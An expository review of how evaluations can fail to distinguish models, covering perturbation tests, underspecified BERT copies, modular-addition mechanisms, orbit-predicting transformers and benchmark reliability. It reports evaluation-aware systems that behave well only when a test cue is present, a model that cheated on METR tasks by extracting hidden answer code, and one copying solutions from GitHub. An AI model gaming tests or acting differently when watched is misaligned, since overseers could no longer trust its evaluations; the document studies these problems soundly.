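### Answers that fit no exponent

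The ratios between the models' reported speeds are more informative than the scores. The table shows the average ratio after each perturbation. Only Qwen2.5-VL was tested with all three kinds.

| Perturbation | Correct ratio | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler scale halved | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Ruler scale doubled | 2 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Picture size halved | 1 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
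| Picture size doubled | 1 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Stated frame rate halved | 0.5 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Stated frame rate doubled | 2 | 4.57 | – | – |

Qwen2.5-VL gave somewhat lower speeds whether the ruler's scale was halved or doubled. Solving log *r* = θ₂ log *a* gives an exponent of 0.33 for halving and −0.31 for doubling. No single exponent fits both, so the formula does not describe this model, and the three perturbations can't determine its θ even though *U* has full rank.

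The formula is a real restriction, because only systems that follow it give the same ratio under a perturbation whatever the starting values. Suppose a model reports the average of the true speed and a habitual guess of 1 metre per second. Doubling a true speed of 1 metre per second raises its answer from 1 to 1.5, a ratio of 1.5. Doubling a true speed of 3 metres per second raises its answer from 2 to 3.5, a ratio of 1.75. The average ratio would then depend on which clips the tester chose.

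Repeating a perturbation at a different strength does not increase the rank of *U*, but here it showed that the formula was wrong. Testers therefore need different strengths to check the model behind the analysis, as well as different perturbations to separate its parameters.

The abstract reports that none of the three models could be distinguished from the same model told to ignore the video. That claim is too strong for Qwen3-VL, whose reported speed rose by 59% when the picture was enlarged. The main text says that these ratios rule out a constant answer. For Gemini, the ratios for single clips varied so much that the researchers could not classify its behaviour.

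Khanbayov and colleagues also replaced the ruler with a written statement of the scale, to test whether the models had failed only because they could not read the ruler. They had predicted how a model that converts pixels into distance should respond, and none of the models responded that way, so reading the ruler was not the only problem. The models may have failed at the conversion, or the unusual mixture of text and video may have confused them.

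All the results come from one recording session with one kind of event, so they are limited evidence of how well these models measure in general. The rank theorem and the blind baseline do not depend on the droplets.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The rank theorem does not distinguish a model that cannot read the ruler from one that deliberately ignores it, because both have θ₂ = 0. A deliberate or learned difference matters more if it appears only outside the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers this problem for alignment tests, which are meant to show whether an AI system follows the goals and rules its developers intend.

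Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a cue correlated with being tested. The cue may be the style of the prompts or a phrase that appears mostly in benchmarks. A system can learn to behave differently when the cue is present without understanding that it is being tested.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
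- The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on the cue.
- At least two of the possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in others.

It concludes that no test limited to those interactions can distinguish the two systems. Good behaviour in the test shows only that the system is one of those that behave well there.

The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. If two systems behave identically in every tested interaction, the test can't separate them, and the proof works without the cue. Moore proved, rather than assumed, that a rival exists for every finite experiment, provided there is no limit on the number of states. As pure mathematics, Santos-Grueiro's theorem therefore adds little to Moore's.

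Santos-Grueiro offers a more plausible rival than a device that counts to ten and then changes its behaviour. Such a device is possible, but nobody has much reason to expect one. Ordinary training, however, could produce a system that responds to a recurring feature of its tests, since training rewards whatever works in the situations it covers. In Laudan's terms, one might reasonably believe in this rival. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that a system can comply fully in a recognisable test and still behave differently outside it.

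The cue also changes which extra tests are useful. Pressing the button an eleventh time exposes the device that counts to ten. But if a system behaves well whenever the cue is present, a thousand more test questions with the same cue would not show how it behaves when the cue is absent.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must cross a bridge over lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. The first agent avoids the lava in any layout, while the second does so only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro wrote the second agent's rule by hand, so the simulation shows how large the hidden difference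 can be but not how often real systems have one.

### Limiting what the cue gives away

A system can behave differently in tests only if something it observes is different there. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest amount by which the probability of any kind of action differs between testing and real use. *I* is the mutual information, in natural units (nats), between what the system observes and whether it is being tested, assuming testing and real use are equally likely. If the observations contain no information about whether the system is being tested, *I* is zero and the system must take each kind of action with the same probability in both situations.

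If the only difference between testing and real use is a cue that correctly indicates whether the system is being tested 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and *V* is at most 10 percentage points. A harmful action that the system never took in testing would then occur at most 10% of the time in real use. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the bound rises to 86 points, which guarantees very little.

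Testers could therefore learn more by making their tests hard to recognise, even without looking inside the system. But the bound covers everything the system observes, including the subject and length of each request. If real users' requests differ from those in the test, *I* may be large even when the test contains no obvious clue. A small *V* also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a difference of one in a million would still allow a thousand harmful actions in a billion uses.

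If testers suspect that a particular cue matters, they can treat it as another input and perturb it. The lava tests could not distinguish the two agents because the guardrails were present in every layout. In the terms of Khanbayov and colleagues, the column of *U* for the guardrails contained only zeros. Removing the guardrails from some layouts would have exposed the second agent, but the testers would first have had to suspect that the guardrails mattered.

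## Experiments on networks with equal scores and different internal mechanisms

Ordinary training can also produce hidden differences like those between the lava agents. Several research groups have trained networks that reach the same score in different ways and compared what the networks learned.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same general-purpose BERT and learned from the same examples, the standard MNLI dataset. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

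On the standard test, which consists of 9,815 new sentence pairs from MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also made mostly the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs, whereas two models with similar scores but unrelated errors would agree on at most about 73%.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for the pairs below. Random guessing would be right half the time.

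| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scores 0% on the first kind of pair accepts every such pair. Even the best copy, at 66%, had not fully learned the difference between subject and object. But the copies had clearly learned different things, and their MNLI scores were too close to reveal it. All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, as in the last row, so a researcher could have found that weakness by testing just one.

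McCoy and colleagues suggested that many different settings of the weights are about equally good at the training task, and that chance decides which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that supports this, in which other researchers grouped the same 100 copies by whether a path of intermediate weights, all with low training error, connects them. Sorting the copies by their HANS results on word-overlap pairs gave almost the same groups. The copies that relied on the shortcut were therefore in a different low-error region from those that did better.

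### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman had called a similar situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

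Underspecification is more serious than the harmless ambiguity of swapping two neurons in a layer, because the BERT copies compute different functions. The standard test contained too few of the inputs on which they disagree to reveal the difference. McCoy and colleagues cite a more extreme case from an artificial task, in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on the ordinary test but from almost 0% to over 90% on another.

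Larger models are not necessarily more consistent between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two models 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, the BERT that McCoy and colleagues used and a version about three times as large. With an unlimited test set, the standard deviation of accuracy would have been about 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

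That variation is in the ordinary score, however, so it doesn't show whether large models with *equal* ordinary scores would differ as widely on a diagnostic test. To find out, someone would have to train a much larger model many times and give every copy both tests.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also differ internally even when they give the same answer to every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned addition modulo 59. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because counting starts again after 12. With modulo 59, there were only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs.

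Zhong and colleagues found two main procedures, which they named the clock and the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers at equal steps around a circle. With twelve numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 lies at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The clock procedure adds the two angles. A network has only the coordinates, so it uses the rules

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

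sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 10 + 3, these give the point (0.87, 0.5), which lies at 30°, the position of the number 1. The network then scores every possible answer, giving higher scores to those positioned closer to this point, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the correct angle of 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, though some lie on the opposite side, at 195°. The lines for the twelve possible answers cut the circle into slices.

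Doubling the angle gives 30° on both sides of the line, because 2 × 195° is a full turn plus 30°. The network can approximate this with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For a midpoint (*x*, *y*), it calculates |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. Here these are about 0.18 and 0.09, which give a direction of 27°, and the nearest number is 1.

If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores:

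clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: about |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance between the midpoint and the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as a comparison of two sums with the same answer shows:

| | 10 + 3 | 0 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on the circle | 300° and 90° | 0° and 30° |
| Direction of the midpoint | 15° | 15° |
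| Distance of the midpoint from the centre | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Clock score of the correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score of the correct answer, with exact doubling | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The pizza procedure fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoints for 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 are both at the centre, although the answers are 0 and 2. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied compensated with six circles that had the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle could be close together on another. It got every sum right with all six circles, but only 32.8% with one.

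### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The clock procedure has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention layers can do. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they fixed at a constant value.

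Both networks answered perfectly, so they could be distinguished only by their scores for each answer, not by the answers themselves. In the pizza procedure, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues calculated how much this score varied among sums with the same difference, as a fraction of how much it varied overall. The fraction was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the one with constant attention, so the difference between the two numbers explained most of the variation in the second network.

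They also nudged the position of each number on the circle and measured the effect on the scores. The pizza procedure uses only the average of the two positions, so nudging either number should have the same effect. In the clock procedure, the effect of nudging one number depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the result was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other. When they tested one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

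The nudging test requires access to the network's internals, but the first test needs only its outputs. An observer who sees only the chosen answer cannot tell the two networks apart, but can do so by also seeing the scores of the answers.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks probably combined the two. Many others used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

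### One algorithm or two?

Later researchers questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different mechanisms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines both transformers and two simpler networks, and describes the transformers only as "claimed" to learn clocks and pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza both implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

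By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any whole number from 0 to 11. For example, 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4, so a number that meets both conditions must be 1.

Because 59 is prime, it can't be divided exactly this way, but the networks come close. One group of neurons in the pizza network goes through 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, so it responds to roughly every fourth number (59/15 is about 3.9). Other groups have different spacings, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups support. The clock network combines its groups in the same way. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of producing the separate clues.

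Both descriptions can be correct, because they apply at different levels of detail. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. That intervention distinguishes the two mechanisms, but removing one whole group of neurons should affect both networks similarly, since each loses one of its clues.

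A researcher can tell whether a network has memorised a table of sums or learned their repeating pattern without knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza procedure. But they would need to know which procedure it uses to predict which sums would go wrong first if someone added noise to the network, because the pizza procedure is weakest when the two numbers being added are on nearly opposite sides of a circle.

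### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the motion of the planets because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a transformer that has learned to predict orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

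A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others from only a few examples. To probe it, they repeatedly trained the model a little further on small artificial data sets and examined how it generalised from them.

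In a simpler task from the same study, someone walks along a corridor with five positions, and a network reads the list of steps (left, right or stay). The network has already learned to predict which step could come next. The researchers then give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 lists, each labelled according to where it ends. If the network keeps track of the position, it should give the same label to any two lists that end in the same place. Across many such labellings, it should also often give different labels to lists that end in different places.

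Vafa and colleagues measured both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next step was always a possible one. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In the orbit experiment, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine a planet's motion in Newton's theory. After the extra training, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

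A more direct test used the force of gravity, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r*. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to predict this force's strength in 9,000 systems. In each of 1,000 test systems, they gave it two known values and had it predict the others, with only the distance changing between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched the predictions. On five samples of test data, the program found five different formulas, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and none was Newton's. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

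### Did the encoding hide the law?

The comparison with the simple method shows that the task is possible given the right quantities, but not why the transformer failed. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions.

The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own set of random starting numbers. Neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones, so the transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from its encoding to the true coordinates explained 86% of their variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances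 accurately.

Vafa and colleagues had tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this worked less well than using bins. Liu and colleagues found that with ordinary numbers, small errors build up from one prediction to the next. When they added random noise to the positions during training, the network learned to correct these errors, and ordinary numbers worked better than bins.

Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal values matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they matched the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse's dimensions. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network was better at long forecasts, because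 a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

The mathematics helps explain why two positions lead to the force. If Δ*t* is the time between observations and the units are chosen to make the sun's pull equal to 1/*r*², the next position is approximately

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − (Δ*t*)² **r**(now)/*r*³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the force. To predict well, a network that receives only two positions has to calculate something very close to that last term. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead.

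These results weaken the conclusion that the original transformer had learned only a collection of unrelated rules. A network can fail a test for Newton's law because it uses a different but coherent method. But Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier, with one planet, one time step and a sun whose mass never changed. Vafa and colleagues had also tried a simpler version, with only two bodies of similar mass, and the search still produced a wrong formula. They kept the bins in that version, so it doesn't answer the objection about encoding.

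### What the probe measures

The inductive bias probe tests what a model does with a few new examples rather than what information it contains. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them. They did not tell the models that these ten numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the force at the other points poorly, although all three could have written down Newton's law on request. Failing such a test is evidence that a model doesn't apply a law without being told to, but not that it lacks the law.

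Vafa and colleagues think this is the right thing to measure because people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. To support this, they took networks that had learned the board game Othello and trained them on new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. They report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between a combined probe score and accuracy on these questions, and conclude that models with a low score do worse.

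The published correlations have no sign, however. Recalculating them from the study's tables gives almost exactly the same magnitudes, but negative, so the networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences this result, so the result isn't good evidence of a negative relationship either. The transformer's probe scores for Othello were mediocre, yet after the extra training it correctly answered which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had never learned the game.

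When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The network's original training had rewarded only the prediction of moves, which probably did little to make it distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can compare a model only with a theory the researchers have chosen. In the orbit study, they tested for Newton's quantities but not for the dimensions of an ellipse, so their results cannot show whether the transformer was using Kepler's method.

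### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the orbit study, a different task revealed the difference between two methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave identically to see whether they differ in what they could easily be changed into.

Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron's output can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how the image takes shape from layer to layer.

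One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more that looked interesting, and the program randomly altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout and random weights, and used stochastic gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. This standard method repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The images from the two networks look identical.

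In the Picbreeder network, the neurons' pictures are symmetrical from an early layer on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, this could open the mouth or make one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, it distorted the picture with no obvious meaning. They selected the examples they printed but published the complete set. To check whether they were looking at the wrong combinations of neurons, they also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of combinations, and found the same contrast.

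They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it stores what should be one piece of information in several places, and entangled, because changing one feature also changes others. The Picbreeder skull descended from pictures that were already symmetrical, and later versions inherited that symmetry. The trained network was instead optimised directly to match the target image. The training algorithm may matter less than having a target. In an earlier study, networks evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image also became larger and more complicated than the originals.

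### Why the organisation could matter for learning

Further training starts from the existing weights and changes them in small steps. If small changes keep a face symmetrical, a network that learns to widen one eye may widen the other as well. If the network represents the two halves separately, it has to learn the change twice. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. A better method learned for one would not improve the other.

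The skulls support this argument only indirectly. Changing one weight shows what images similar networks would produce, but training changes all the weights together in a direction that reduces the error. Training might therefore find a good path from the patchwork skull to a new face that no single-weight change would reveal. A direct test would train both networks on the same new pictures and compare how many examples and training steps they need.

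Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. This suggests the model did not use one general method of addition, but the result doesn't show what the model used instead.

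GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have learned a single method, or its training may have covered enough cases for several separate methods to give the right answer. As the skulls show, correct outputs are compatible with either explanation.

### From existence to frequency

The networks trained for these experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters, and most had a single narrow task. The results prove that networks with equal scores can have different mechanisms, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in large language models, which are far bigger and learn from far more varied data.

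More varied data could push a model towards general methods, because a shortcut that works for one kind of problem fails on others. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible, but think more examples might only produce more separate methods with a lower error. The researchers in these experiments chose tasks in which they could recognise the rival mechanisms, such as sums on a circle or orbits with a known law. To estimate how common hidden differences are in large models, they would need many models with matched scores and a way to detect mechanisms nobody had anticipated.

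## What the benchmark results of released AI models show

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT a hundred times, but outsiders cannot do this with a large commercial model, so most public evidence about released models comes from benchmark scores. A score depends on the model, on what the testers count as a solution, and on the software that connects the model to the test.

### Three time horizons for one model

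METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how well models handle long software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as that time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an evaluation published in June. The result depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

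| Attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these values robust. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data.

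If we want to know what the model could do without cheating, the cheating attempts are missing data, like the unanswered surveys in the earlier example of partial identification. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is wrong if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

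Results from another benchmark show that a model that copies solutions can still be able to solve many, but not all, of the same tasks without copying. SWE-Bench Pro gives models real software projects and asks them to fix bugs or add features. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied the official solution from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks and failed the other 114.

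METR relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Two scores from two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

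A harness is the software that shows a model each state of a game and carries out the action the model chooses. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

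| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard results, the score rises by 45 points between low and maximum effort, but with the other harness the effort setting hardly matters. Someone who saw only the Standard results might conclude that the games require a lot of reasoning.

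The 62.7% result could mean that the model failed to work out the rules of many games, or that it worked them out and then lost track of them. The Provider Adapter results favour the second explanation, because the model solves almost everything when it can keep its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this finding.

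ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing scores across harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

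### Tests whose answers are in the training data

Contamination means that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified, a predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, is especially prone to contamination because its 500 tasks come from popular open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a problem description and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its solution works.

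OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details the description did not mention. For example, one test imports the function "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

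That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed them all could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further progress would soon have required models to guess or remember unstated details.

Some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning stated that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also tested for memorized material by prompting models from three companies, including itself, and all of them reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some tasks.

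These flawed tasks are more useful than sound ones for finding out how a model reached its answer. A model can pass a sound task through skill or memory, but skill alone can hardly explain how it knew the name of a parameter that the task didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

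### What a drop after rewriting shows

Researchers who suspect contamination can change the questions and test the model again. Suppose a benchmark asks how many pencils there are in 3 boxes of 12. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why recall and reasoning should respond differently to two kinds of change, which here would be:

| Change to the question | A model that recalls the answer | A model that calculates it |
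|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in new words | May not recognise the question | Answers 36 |
| Four boxes instead of three | Still answers 36 | Answers 48 |

The change in meaning is the better test, because recall predicts one particular wrong answer. A failure after rewording could have many other causes.

*MemoReason* (2026) uses this difference. It replaces familiar names in documents with invented ones and asks nine models questions that require reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed with the names. On questions whose answers stayed the same, the change in score ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models did significantly worse. If invented names simply made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen about equally on both groups of questions.

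Another way to rule out added difficulty is to rewrite tasks that the model can't have seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They reworded the task descriptions, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it, and renamed files and functions. A class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps.

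This is good evidence that the models relied on something familiar in the old tasks, but it doesn't show that they remembered the solutions. A programmer who knows a project well would also be slower if someone renamed all its files. Chen and colleagues found that more than 80% of the models' extra steps went into exploring the code, which knowledge of the project would explain at least as well as memory of a particular fix. Buyers might regard knowledge of the project as a useful skill, and they would want a benchmark to exclude only remembered fixes.

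Without such controls, a drop is hard to interpret. *RepoReasoner* (2026) reports that seven models lost 3.0 to 8.8 points when they had to predict the output of rewritten code, and takes this to confirm that memorisation contributes to their success. The same drop could occur if the rewritten code were merely harder to follow. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The paper presents this as a way to separate recall from reasoning, but an irrelevant detail can also distract someone reasoning from scratch. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which distorted the text of competition mathematics problems, Claude refused many of the altered questions. A refusal lowers the score but does not show whether the model could have solved the problem.

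The rewritten questions can also have wrong answer keys. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked three automatic rewriting methods on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and found that 13 to 20% of the new reference answers were incorrect. A perfect model would therefore appear to lose 13 to 20 points. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a proof-checking program had verified. Many small models still did worse on these, and one lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. But other models improved, often because the new versions were clearer, so the rewriting changed the difficulty as well as the wording.

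### Contamination that survives rewriting

A model can also pass the rewritten test because its training data contained essentially the same problems in different words or code. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. The usual filters look for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

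The researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. When they mixed the duplicates into other training data at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

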